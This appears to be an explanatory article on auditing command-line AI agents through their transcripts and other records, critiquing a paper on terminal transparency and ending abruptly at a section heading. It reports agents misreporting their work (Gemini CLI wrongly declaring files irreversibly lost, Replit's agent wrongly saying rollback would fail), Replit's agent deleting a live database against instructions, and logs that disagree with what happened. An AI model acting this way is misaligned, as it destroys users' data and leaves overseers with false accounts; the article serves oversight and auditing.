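# Command-line transcripts as a way to inspect and audit AI agents

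## What a command-line agent does and what gets recorded

A command-line agent is a language model that operates a computer through text commands, as programmers have long done at a terminal. A person describes a task in ordinary language, usually a software task, and the agent looks through files, runs programs, edits code and reports what it did. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Antigravity CLI. Antigravity CLI recently replaced Gemini CLI, which stopped serving individual accounts on 18 June 2026, according to *Gemini CLI Is Being Retired*, a notice from the software vendor Nowledge.

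An agent's work passes through the terminal as text, so a program can save it. A transcript is the saved sequence of prompts, model messages, commands and outputs from one session. People read it to find out what an agent did, why it did so, or who should have stopped it. Whether it can answer these questions depends first on what gets recorded, which program records it, how long the file is kept, and who can edit it afterwards.

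### The loop

A shell is the program in a terminal window that reads a line of text, starts the program named in it, and prints the output. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `pytest` runs a Python project's automatic tests. When a program ends, it also returns a small whole number to the shell, called its exit code. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure or some special outcome. Pytest returns 1 if a test failed, but the search tool `grep` also returns 1 when it finds no match, so readers need some knowledge of the program to interpret its exit code.

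An agent is a language model working in a loop with a second program, the harness. The model only receives and returns text, so the harness runs programs for it. The harness first gathers standing instructions, a list of available tools, and the user's request into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The model then returns either a plain message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool with the argument `pytest -q`. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and may pause to ask a person. It then passes the command to a shell, captures the printed output and the exit code, adds both to the context, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

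A long session can exceed the maximum size of a model's context. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a threshold at which Codex automatically compacts the history, and the model then continues from the shortened version. A warning on line 40 of a transcript may therefore no longer be in the model's context by line 4,000. An agent can also start other agents for parts of a job, so an investigator may have several transcripts to read for one request. Codex allows six threads at once by default.

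The following session is invented. The project is a small web shop, and the user has noticed that a test fails.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The cart tests fail. Find out why and fix it." | User's prompt |
| 2 | `pytest -q` runs and prints `1 failed, 41 passed`, with the detail that a discounted total came to 95 where the test expects 90 | Tool call, output, exit code 1 |
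| 3 | The agent opens `cart.py`, which contains `price - price * rate / 2` | Tool call (read a file), output |
| 4 | The agent removes `/ 2` from that line | Tool call (edit a file), confirmation from the harness |
| 5 | `pytest -q` runs again and prints `42 passed` | Tool call, output, exit code 0 |
| 6 | "The code halved the discount by mistake. I corrected it and all tests pass." | Model's closing message; no tool call, so the loop ends |

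The output and exit code in step 5 come from pytest by way of the harness, while the sentence in step 6 is text from the model, and nothing in the loop ensures that it agrees with step 5. An exit code can also be misleading. If the model had sent `pytest -q | tail -n 1` in step 2, to print only the last line of the results, most shells would by default have returned the exit code of `tail`, which would have been 0 even though a test was still failing.

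### Six records of the same session

This session can leave traces in six places, and they differ in who controls them.

| Record | Writer | Default lifetime | Who can change or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal display | Harness | Until the window closes or its buffer runs out | The user |
| Local transcript | Harness | 30 days in Claude Code; until someone deletes it in Codex | Any program or person with the user's file permissions |
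| Exported telemetry | Harness, sending to a collector | No export at all unless someone enables it; then as the collector's owner decides | The collector's administrators |
| Provider-side log | The company that runs the model | Often 30 days, with exceptions both ways | The provider; users can delete some of it |
| System log | Operating system, network equipment or the service contacted | As an administrator decides | Administrators of that system |
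| Changed files and version history | The agent's tools for the files; a version-control program for the history | Until someone overwrites the file or rewrites the history | Anyone with write access |

The terminal display is the record most users see, and it is the weakest. The harness formats it for a person watching, so it may collapse forty lines of test output into one. Settings also change what appears. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes one setting that hides the model's reasoning and another that shows the raw reasoning when the model supplies it. Saving the screen does not help much. In July 2026 a user posted a feature request, *AGY CLI lacks structured observability layer for headless orchestration*, after trying to capture Antigravity CLI's screen to connect it to chat programs. The capture produced terminal control codes, spinner animations and overwritten lines, and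 the user's software could not reliably detect when a yes-or-no question was waiting. Codex can write a plaintext log of its interface, but only if the user sets a log directory.

The local transcript is much fuller. Claude Code writes one file per session under `~/.claude/projects/` in the user's home folder, using JSONL, a format with one labelled data record per line. According to Anthropic, the file includes anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. In the sample session, it contains pytest's full report and the text the agent read from `cart.py`. If the agent reads a file of passwords, the transcript will also contain those passwords, unencrypted.

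Codex keeps comparable files, which it calls rollouts, in dated folders under `~/.codex/sessions/`. In *Codex CLI Rollout Files*, Vaughan (2026) calls a rollout "a complete, append-only transcript of everything the agent saw, thought, executed, and produced". This overstates what is recorded, since the reasoning text that reaches a user's machine may be a provider's summary of the model's chain of thought. Codex also keeps a shorter `history.jsonl`, which an auditor should not mistake for a rollout. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), a survey of the files that agents leave on a computer, lists both, along with a separate folder for archived sessions.

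For Antigravity CLI, Kramer found a history file, a database of conversation summaries and folders of conversations under `~/.gemini/antigravity-cli/`. Traces, a vendor whose software reads agent sessions, describes a file there, `transcript_full.jsonl`, with prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Yet the July feature request asked Google to add such a file; the user may have missed the folder or wanted a documented format to build on. The Antigravity records have no identifier that links a result to its call, so Traces matches each result to the most recent preceding call. This works when commands run one at a time, as in the sample, but if several run at once, a reader could attach an output to the wrong command.

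How long these files last varies widely. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting, but by default it keeps those from its desktop application indefinitely. Willison (2025), a developer with 379 MB of Claude Code logs, objected to the deletion and recommended a setting of 99,999 days (about 274 years). A user can also tell Claude Code to write no transcript, or erase a project's transcripts with one command. Codex also saves its history by default, and OpenAI provides one setting to turn this off and another to cap the history file by dropping the oldest entries. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*, explains that archiving a session marks it inactive but keeps the rollout. Aident's *Codex Session JSONL Filling Your Disk*, a guide that the vendor tested in July 2026, adds that the file keeps taking up space until the user runs `codex delete`.

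An append-only transcript can still be edited later, because the term describes only how the harness writes to it. According to Anthropic, the operating system's file permissions are the only safeguard on Claude Code's transcripts. The developer, or any program running under the same account, can therefore change a line. That includes commands the agent runs, unless a sandbox (a set of limits that the operating system enforces) blocks them. Codex's default sandbox allows writing only to the project folder and temporary folders, so an agent would ordinarily need approval to change its own rollout. Neither safeguard provides a check that would expose an edit, as a tamper-evident log would. *Codex CLI Session Archiving* (Vaughan, 2026) relays a report from Codex's issue tracker that the program creates session files with permissions that let every user of the machine read them.

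Companies that want a copy outside the developer's reach can have the harness send events to a central collector, usually in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at the software company Elastic collects events from its engineers' machines this way. It reports that Claude Code's telemetry is opt-in and redacts prompts and tool arguments by default, and Anthropic's monitoring documentation confirms both points. For step 5 of the sample, a default export would include the tool's name, a success flag, the running time, the input and output sizes in bytes, and where the permission came from. It would not include the command `pytest -q` or its output, `42 passed`. For the user's request in step 1, it would include the length but not the text.

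Separate switches add the prompts and the tool arguments. Turning on prompts also turns on the text of the model's replies, unless the administrator sets the replies separately. Another switch adds tool output to traces, which are exports that link each request to the actions that followed from it. Traces leave out the output of calls that raise an error, though these are often the calls an investigator wants. No setting exports the model's extended thinking, which Claude Code strips even from copies of the raw traffic. Anthropic warns that the transcript format is internal and changes between versions, so any update may break software that joins telemetry to transcripts.

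OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, with export off and prompts redacted by default. But Codex's event for a finished tool call includes a snippet of the output, so `42 passed` could reach the collector while the user's request stays redacted.

Who controls the export settings matters as much as the defaults. With Claude Code, an administrator can fix the collector's address for all users. A settings file inside a project cannot start an export, but it can turn one off unless the administrator has fixed that setting too. Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files. The vendors also collect operational data for themselves, which is easy to confuse with the export. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists measurements such as latency and reliability, which don't include code or file paths. A settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*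 shows an "Enable Telemetry" option switched on, but an auditor can't tell from that alone whether the user's employer receives any record.

The model's provider holds another copy, because the harness has to send it the context on every turn. That copy can include the standing instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, and some enterprise customers can arrange for no retention. It keeps consumer data for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows the data to be used to improve future models. Separate rules apply to conversations that Anthropic's automated systems flag as violations of its usage policy. When a user deletes a Codex chat, OpenAI schedules it for removal from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* lists exceptions for security, safety and legal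 duties, and for de-identified data that the user allowed the company to use. The developer can't edit the provider's log, so it is useful as a check on the local transcript. But the log contains only what the harness sent and the model returned, so both records omit any change on the user's disk that no output mentioned.

System logs do not depend on the harness. An operating system can record which programs started and under whose account, a company's network equipment can record connections, and a website or database that the agent contacts can log its requests. Ordinary Linux and Windows machines do not record every program start until an administrator enables process auditing, and a shell's history file for a person typing will normally not contain an agent's commands. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud send all outbound traffic through a proxy for audit logging. System logs lack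 the user's request to the agent and the agent's reasoning, so they can show that `pytest` ran at 14:02 under a developer's name, but little about why. The name can also mislead, because Claude Code sessions that a developer starts use that developer's identity rather than a separate account. Distinguishing the agent's commands from the developer's may require tracing which program launched them.

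Finally, the changed files themselves are a record. Step 4 changed `cart.py`, and if the project uses Git, the standard version-control program, anyone can compare the file with the last saved version. Git stores a version only when someone commits one, so if the agent had tried two wrong repairs before the right one without committing them, Git would show only the final state. It also wouldn't show changes to files that the project tells it to ignore. OpenAI advises users to start from a clean Git state and commit often, so that they can isolate and undo the agent's changes. In Codex's default sandbox, Git's own folder is read-only, so an agent may need approval even to commit. People with write access can rewrite Git history, though copies on other machines make that harder to hide.

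### When one command starts many

Suppose that in another invented session the agent runs a script, a file of commands that was already in the project. The transcript contains the line `./reset_test_data.sh`, the output `done` and exit code 0. The script itself reads:

```
rm -rf "$DATA_DIR"/*
psql shop_test < seed.sql > /dev/null
nohup ./sync_images.sh > /dev/null 2>&1 &
echo done
```

The first line deletes everything in a folder whose name comes from a variable, `DATA_DIR`. The transcript doesn't include the variable's value or the names of the deleted files, and if the variable were empty, the line would target the top level of the disk. The second line loads data into a database and discards the normal output. The third starts another script in the background, which may still be copying images after the harness has recorded the result. The last line prints `done`, and the exit code 0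 applies only to that line, so it doesn't show whether the first three succeeded.

So the transcript can be completely accurate and still miss nearly everything that happened. Codex's rollouts have the same limit. They record the commands the harness ran, but the processes those commands started appear only if they printed something. If the agent had written the script during the session, the transcript would contain its text in an earlier tool call. Claude Code gives the agent a scratch folder for such helper scripts, where it can create and edit files without asking permission, but the operating system may clear that folder before anyone looks. Even with the script's text, a reader would need to know the value of `DATA_DIR` when the script ran.

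Other records fill only part of the gap. Git would reveal missing files that it tracks, but developers often configure it to ignore data folders. A process audit would list the background script, and it would list `rm` with the actual file names because the shell replaces the `*` before starting the program. It could still miss actions that the shell performs itself without starting a new program, such as emptying a file by redirecting output into it. Telemetry does not cover what happens inside the script either, because Claude Code does not pass its export settings to the programs it launches. With tracing on, it does pass them an identifier that they can attach to their own records, but this helps only if their developers built in support for it.

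Restrictions can apply to processes that the transcript doesn't record. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, and OpenAI says its rules on network destinations also cover the scripts and subprocesses that a command spawns. Those rules could stop `sync_images.sh` from sending the images to an outside server, even though the script's name appears nowhere in the transcript.

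## The argument that the terminal makes agents transparent

Graphical programs replaced text terminals partly because people found commands hard to remember. In *Terminal Is All You Need*, Alexandre De Masi (2026) argues that AI agents give the terminal a new advantage, because a person can read what an agent does in the same place and form as the agent does it. De Masi, who works at the University of Geneva, presented the paper as a poster in April 2026 at a workshop of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The workshop's call for participation asked for position papers of four to six pages and said that at least two committee members or organisers would review each one. De Masi reasons from older theory and other people's measurements, and reports no user study.

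### Three properties and one stream of text

De Masi starts by noting that competing companies have settled on much the same design. Claude Code, Codex and the agent mode of Cursor, a graphical code editor, all take a request in words and answer with a running stream of text. De Masi attributes this to three properties.

Representational compatibility means that the agent and the interface use the same format. A language model takes in and produces text, and so does a shell. When the model writes `mkdir app/auth`, those characters are the command. An agent that operates a graphical program from screenshots has to interpret the image, work out which pixels form the Save button, and turn that into coordinates for a click, and it can make a mistake at each step.

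Transparency of the medium means that people can inspect the agent's actions, reasoning and history where the work happens. De Masi's central claim is that one stream of text serves as communication, explanation, chronological record and approval mechanism. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a fix to a login bug. The agent reports that it is reading `auth.py` and has found a missing check on line 42. It then shows a two-line change and asks whether to apply it. The user types `y`, and the terminal shows that all 14 tests passed. The remark about line 42 is the explanation, the order of the lines is the record, and the `y` is the approval, all without a separate dashboard or review form.

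Plain language lowers the barriers to participation. To list all Python files larger than a megabyte, a user once had to know the options of the `find` command, but can now just ask. Users can also intervene in plain language. In another of De Masi's examples, the agent proposes a plan for checking a web form, and the user tells it to skip the password rule and require unique usernames instead. The agent revises the plan before it changes any code.

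The strongest part of the argument is that a shell command is both the instruction the computer runs and a record people can read. Most work records are written after the fact, so when a technician writes "replaced the valve", the reader has to trust the note. With a shell command, the user approves the same text that the shell runs, and an investigator can read it a month later. This record exists even when nobody expected an investigation, because the agent could not have acted without producing it.

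This holds only for what the command spells out, which is very little when the command runs a script such as `./reset_test_data.sh`. De Masi also treats the terminal display and the fuller transcript as a single stream. The format lets the user refuse a change, but it doesn't ensure that they read it before typing `y`.

### ReAct and SWE-agent

De Masi's stream combines two earlier ideas. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model alternate between written thoughts and actions. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it is added to the context and guides the next step. Yao and colleagues said people could inspect this reasoning and steer the agent by editing a thought partway through a run.

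A hand check of 50 ReAct runs that reached the right answer on multi-step questions found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of them, compared with 14% when the model reasoned without searching. So even in the early tests, a correct result could come with a false account of how the model got there. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success on planning tasks to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, rather than to mixing thoughts and actions. This gives people who read the thoughts less reason to assume that the thoughts made the agent succeed.

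*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) contributed the idea of an agent-computer interface, a set of commands and responses designed for a language model. Its file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, its search returns at most 50 results, and its editor rejects changes that break the code's syntax. If a command prints nothing, the interface adds a sentence confirming that it ran successfully. The interface also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each in the model's context, so the full record can contain details that the model no longer had, as with Codex's compaction.

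### One task through three interfaces

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to set the price of a blue mug to €12. The agent could run a command-line program that comes with the shop's software, click through the administration page in a browser, or send a request directly to the shop's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the shop's software.

| | Terminal | Graphical interface driven by clicks | Raw API |
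|---|---|---|---|
| Basic record | `shop set-price blue-mug 12.00`, then `blue-mug: 15.00 -> 12.00` | Click at (412, 310), type `12.00`, click at (655, 702), with a screenshot after each step | `PATCH /items/8841` with `{"p":1200}`, then the status code `204` |
| Read | Product, old price and new price | The page as it looked; the coordinates alone mean little | The full request, but the reader needs the documentation to know that 8841 is the mug, `p` is a price in cents and 204 means success |
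| Search | `blue-mug` finds every such change across many sessions | Typed text is searchable; the product's name is not, unless software extracts it from the images | `8841` works once the reader knows the number |
| Quote | Two lines pasted into a report | A screenshot with an explanation | One line with an explanation |
| Rerun | Paste the command, given the same program and permissions | Replay the clicks, which may miss if the page layout has changed | Send the request again with valid credentials |

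The terminal transcript is the easiest to understand in this example, partly because the imaginary program's author chose clear names and informative output. Many real commands print nothing when they succeed. Agents also often call APIs from the terminal with programs such as `curl`, and the transcript then contains values like `8841` and `1200`. De Masi describes raw APIs as text that remains opaque to human overseers, but the same text can appear in a terminal. Clear names and informative output matter more for transparency than whether the agent uses a terminal.

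*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the terminal as the medium an agent acts through from the terminal as the interface a person sees. An agent inside a graphical editor may do nearly all its work through shell commands, while a program that accepts requests at a terminal may do its work elsewhere. The evidence the survey lists for inspection includes command output, exit codes, logs and diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change). A harness can save all of these whether or not anyone has a terminal open.

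Agents may come to do more of their work through APIs. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) proposes redesigning software so that machines can call it directly, and treats agent-computer interfaces as a transitional step. Whether people could follow that work would then depend on whether the software's designers chose names and responses with human readers in mind.

A graphical record can include warnings that a terminal transcript lacks. If the administration page had shown a banner saying that the new price would apply in all three of the owner's shops, the screenshot would contain it. The transcript would contain that warning only if the command-line program printed it.

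De Masi accepts that graphical agents can also keep written logs. The paper recommends a lasting record of every click, on-screen notes that explain the agent's reasoning, and plans that users can edit. It also suggests giving agents the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that screen readers for blind people use. A log could then record "click Save price" instead of two coordinates. De Masi's claim is therefore that terminal tools have these features by default, while designers of graphical agents have to add them.

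Some designers already combine text records with screenshots. Magentic-UI, a browser agent, lists its actions in words and links them to screenshots. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix graphical programs, command lines, code and browsers. Its automated judge inspects files, screenshots, logs and action traces. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses a mouse and a shell on the same virtual machine, so a reviewer of one session might need both screenshots and text records.

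### What the performance figures support

As evidence for representational compatibility, De Masi cites a gain of 10.7 percentage points for SWE-agent on a benchmark of real software repairs. But that comparison was between two text interfaces. SWE-agent's purpose-built interface outperformed the default Linux shell, which its researchers describe as made for humans. The result supports designing text interfaces for agents and counts somewhat against the plain terminal.

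The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In Yang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 tasks through their interface and the shell agent solved 7.33%, which gives the 10.7-point gain. But only SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt. With a demonstration, the shell agent solved 11.0%, which reduces the gap to 7 points. When neither agent has one, the scores are 16.3% and 7.33%, a gap of 9 points. De Masi's other figure, a gain of up to 20% when agents act by writing Python instead of structured function calls, also compares two kinds of text. All these numbers measure how often agents finish tasks, not whether people can follow the work.

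For graphical agents, De Masi cites a 2024 success rate of 12.24% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 72.36% for humans. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. This is higher than the human score on the original, although the two versions are not strictly comparable.

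XLANG Lab then built 108 harder tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them, with an average partial score of 54.8%. The researchers write that the failures "are not about basic GUI control or coding". Agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. De Masi calls translating pixels into actions the main bottleneck for graphical agents, which fits the 2024 results better than these newer ones. An agent could forget a constraint just as easily in a terminal. Leading agents also averaged more than 300 steps per task, so a reviewer would have a lot to read in either medium.

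### The experiment De Masi proposed

De Masi suggests testing the argument with a within-subjects study, in which each participant would oversee the same agent task through both a transparent text stream and an opaque graphical replay. The researchers would measure whether participants' trust matched the agent's reliability, whether they intervened correctly, and how the task turned out.

The design compares transparent text with opaque graphics, so text could do better only because it is transparent. A fairer test would include a graphical replay with a good action log, and perhaps a terminal session full of terse commands. Participants who watch the same task twice would also know where the error was the second time, so they would need different tasks of similar difficulty.

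No one appears to have published this experiment as of early October 2026. The closest is *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), in which 37 people supervised replayed runs of a graphical agent in two ways. In one, they watched a video of the screen beside a chat with progress updates. In the other, they used a console called TaskVM, which listed the values the agent should set, the values it had to leave alone, and the values currently on screen.

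On seven-point scales, participants rated the console 5.54 for trust and the chat 4.36, and they also felt more able to correct the agent with the console. Yet in each condition, their interventions at the scripted moment succeeded in 12 of 35 scored cases. Participants were about 70% confident in their own understanding in both conditions, while 57% answered every question about the task correctly with the console and 45% did with the chat. Those percentages come from only about 20 sets of answers each, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the study gives a reason not to use trust as a measure of oversight. The chat was closer than the console to De Masi's stream, although it showed progress updates rather than commands and their output.

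*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also used a within-subjects design, on websites with manipulative features. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's graphical agent Operator. This design compares overseeing an agent with working alone, so it doesn't show how text and graphics differ.

### Readable, understood and true

De Masi's argument mostly concerns whether people can read a transcript. A person can read a line without understanding what it means for the task, and can understand a line that is false.

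In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) dispute that terminals are easy to read. They argue that the single stream De Masi praises mixes reasoning, tool logs and proposed actions, so users, especially non-experts, struggle to find what needs their attention. In one of their examples, Claude Code asked the user to choose a machine-learning framework before showing the later steps of the plan. Their alternative, a review page in the browser, laid out the whole plan as editable cards. They illustrate it with three walkthroughs but report no controlled study, so their case, like De Masi's, rests on design reasoning.

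*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on understanding. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills worked on a series of short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the available checks did not catch. The participants could read the requirements and the code, run their own tests and question the agent, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They still failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

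De Masi's login example ends with passing tests, and these participants had a passing check too. De Masi also presents transparency as a response to misplaced confidence, citing a study in which experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI assistants but believed they were faster. In the defect experiment, participants had the relevant text in front of them and were often confident anyway.

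In the same experiment, beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These rates are rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Plain language lowers the barrier for beginners by letting them start the work and redirect it. But to redirect it for the right reason, they first have to notice that something is wrong, which seems to take knowledge of programming.

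An agent's log can be inaccurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes people using Magentic-UI to order food. One participant believed the log when it showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. In another task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it could not find, and only three of those participants noticed.

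The researchers then built a display that linked each requirement of the task to the supporting evidence. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% against 73%. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 on the older display. The researchers warn that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability".

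The participant with the food order could have caught the mistake by comparing the log with the cart. Terminal users can make a similar check if they can tell a program's output from the model's messages. In De Masi's login example, the final line about 14 passing tests has no label, so a reader can't tell from the screen whether the test program, the harness or the model produced it. A transcript that stores tool output separately from model messages can show where the line came from, but not whether the model's stated reasons for an action are the real ones.

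## Reading one transcript: the Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out coding agents, asked Google's Gemini CLI to reorganise a folder on his Windows computer. The files disappeared from the folder, and the agent told him it had lost them for good. In his published account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, Gupta concluded that the agent had failed to create a destination folder and that the files had then overwritten one another.

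Gupta later found the files. In a message on Gemini CLI's GitHub page, he apologised for the alarm and said that they were in "the C:\ root", the top level of his main drive. The last comment in a Hacker News discussion of his post, reproduced on the site frontpage, quotes this message. The correction relies on his word as the commenter quoted it, but the commands themselves already gave good reasons to doubt both the agent's account and the diagnosis.

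### The session, command by command

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files in it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". He didn't say where the destination folder should be. The agent chose to put it beside the working folder, using the path `..\anuraag_xyz project`. In a path, `..` means one level up, which here should have been the desktop.

The commenters quoted the main commands and the agent's messages but mostly paraphrased the outputs. The table follows their descriptions, and its last column is an inference that takes the later discovery into account.

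| Step | Command or action | Output, as commenters described it | What the agent said or assumed | Probable state of the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rename the working folder | Not quoted; apparently a failure | It couldn't rename the folder it was in and would try another approach | Unchanged |
| 2 | `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | No error | The new folder existed beside the working folder | A new folder existed, but perhaps not on the desktop. **Earliest point for a check** |
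| 3 | `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | Not quoted | The move had worked | The loose files had left the working folder |
| 4 | List the working folder | Subfolders only | It had not expected the subfolders to remain | Subfolders still in place, because `move *` takes only files |
| 5 | Move the subfolders separately | Not quoted | These moves had worked too | The working folder was empty, or nearly so |
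| 6 | Search for the files | Nothing found; no such folder on the desktop | It had lost the data | Files intact at the top of the C: drive |

The output and the agent's words have separate columns because, as in the web shop session, nothing ensures that they agree. A reader should work out the state of the disk from the commands, their outputs and knowledge of how the commands behave, not from the agent's words. The reader should also examine the places where the agent relied on something that no output had shown.

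Step 2 is the first of these. `mkdir` creates a folder and prints nothing when it succeeds, so the lack of an error message was a reason to think that a folder now existed somewhere. It didn't show that the folder was on the desktop. Listing the destination before moving any files would have checked whether it was there.

The check would have needed the folder's full path, starting from `C:\`. If the shell resolved `..` to somewhere other than the desktop, `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would have looked in that same wrong place, found the new folder and seemed to confirm that it was in the right place.

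The listing in step 4 was a second warning. The agent had expected `move *` to take everything, and the listing showed that it had misunderstood the command. This was a good time to look at the destination and count the files there, but the agent moved the subfolders instead.

### Testing the diagnosis

The transcript shows that the agent ran `mkdir` and then `move`, that only subfolders remained afterwards, and that later searches found nothing. It does not show that `mkdir` failed. The agent guessed this after the files had gone missing, writing in its closing statement that the command "likely failed silently".

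Gupta expanded the guess into a full explanation in his post. He wrote that if a destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the destination's name, so `move *` gave every file the name `anuraag_xyz project`, each replacing the one before it until only the last survived. He added that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line, had written this part with the help of AI, and would welcome corrections from experts.

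To check the explanation, a reader needs to know how `move` works, which the transcript doesn't show. The explanation is partly right: if someone moves the single file `notes.txt` to `..\archive` and no folder called `archive` exists, Windows moves the file up one level and renames it `archive`. But two commenters said that Windows refuses to do this with several files at once and prints "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third said that Windows would create the missing folder and put the files in it. These claims conflict, and anyone with a Windows machine could quickly test them. If either is right, the files don't overwrite one another.

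Commenters also checked the Microsoft page that the post cited and could not find the behaviour the post described. One pointed out that `move` normally prompts for confirmation before replacing an existing file, but not when a batch file (a saved list of commands) runs it. So someone defending the diagnosis would also have to show how the harness passed the command to Windows.

The best argument against the diagnosis comes from step 4. If `mkdir` had failed and Windows had then refused to move several files to a missing folder, the files would still have been in the working folder when the agent listed it, but they were gone. It is more likely that `mkdir` had worked and the files had moved into the new folder. Overwriting would also have left one file called `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop, but a commenter who went through the output found no such file. Another commenter concluded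 that the files had to be somewhere on the disk and suggested looking in the root folder.

All of this depends on which shell ran the commands. Windows has two common ones, Command Prompt and PowerShell, and `move` runs different code in each. Gemini CLI used Command Prompt by default, but a transcript that gives only the word `move` doesn't show which shell ran it. The exact output of step 3 would have helped, because `move` in Command Prompt prints the number of files it moved. A line reporting a dozen moved files would have shown that the command wasn't rejected.

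Gupta found where the files went, but that doesn't explain why they went there. In step 3, `*` apparently matched the files in the working folder, so the shell seems to have been in the right place, but `..` led to the wrong one. One commenter's guess, still unconfirmed, is that the harness had reached the folder through a link, which is a second path to the same folder. Windows normally works out `..` from the path as written, so a link directly under `C:\` would fit both facts.

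The change journal that Windows usually keeps for each drive could have narrowed this down. It lists the files that programs create, rename and delete. Moving a file within one drive counts as a rename, and the journal records the destination folder, so an investigator could have found Gupta's files without searching the whole drive. But the journal doesn't record which program made each change, so it could not have shown why the shell interpreted `..` as it did. That would take a record of the shell's working folder at the start of each command.

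### The agent's confession as evidence

The agent's closing statement reads like a full admission. It says "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and refers to a review of the commands that confirmed its "gross incompetence". A reader might trust it more for that, since people seldom exaggerate their own mistakes. But it makes several separate claims, and they don't all hold up:

- The claim that `mkdir` had failed was probably wrong, for the reasons above.
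- The claim that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location was right, and gave Gupta a reason to keep looking.
- The agent also said that security limits stopped it from searching outside the project folder. Its own commands had already used paths outside that folder, so this is doubtful, though the limits may have applied to some of its tools and not to others.
- The claim that the loss was irreversible was wrong. An agent that could not search the rest of the disk had no basis for it.

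The false conclusion then spread. Slashdot, relaying a report by the news site Mashable, repeated the explanation that only the last file had survived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* attributes to Gupta the claim that the agent had permanently deleted his files. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "irreversible data loss". All three accounts of the file loss appear to trace back to Gupta's one session and its first diagnosis, though someone who found all three might take them for independent confirmation.

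The commenters disagreed about whether it is worth asking an agent what went wrong. One argued that it can be, because the agent's context may contain output that the terminal display left out, and because a model can read a long session much faster than a person can. This commenter treated the answer as a lead, and would investigate further if it turned up something unexpected. Another replied that the model will produce a plausible story whatever happened, and suggested testing this by inventing a session, giving it to the model as its own, and asking why it took those actions. In that commenter's experience, the model gives reasons for the actions even though it never took them.

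These positions are compatible if the answer is used only to direct a search. "The `mkdir` command failed" is useful when it leads someone to look at step 2 and list the destination. Gupta's trouble was that a second round of AI analysis, by Gemini and Claude, built on the first answer and could not replace a search of the drive. He wrote on GitHub that the Gemini CLI responses and this later analysis had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole".

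### The Replit database

The discussion of Gupta's post also links to a report about Replit, a service where people build software by describing it to an agent. That month Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, said Replit's agent had deleted his live database after he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised.

Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent reportedly told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data.

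Gemini CLI and Replit's agent both made the damage sound worse than it was, so readers can't correct an agent's account just by assuming that it plays down its errors. Exaggerated damage reports can also cause harm, because a user who believes the data are gone may stop looking for them, or may keep working and overwrite data that could still have been recovered.

The two claims needed different checks. Gupta needed to search the whole drive for the name of one missing file. Lemkin had to attempt the restoration, because even a perfect transcript of the deletion would not have shown which backups the service still held. Restoring into a separate copy is safer where the service allows it, because a failed attempt does no further damage.

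### When other records survive

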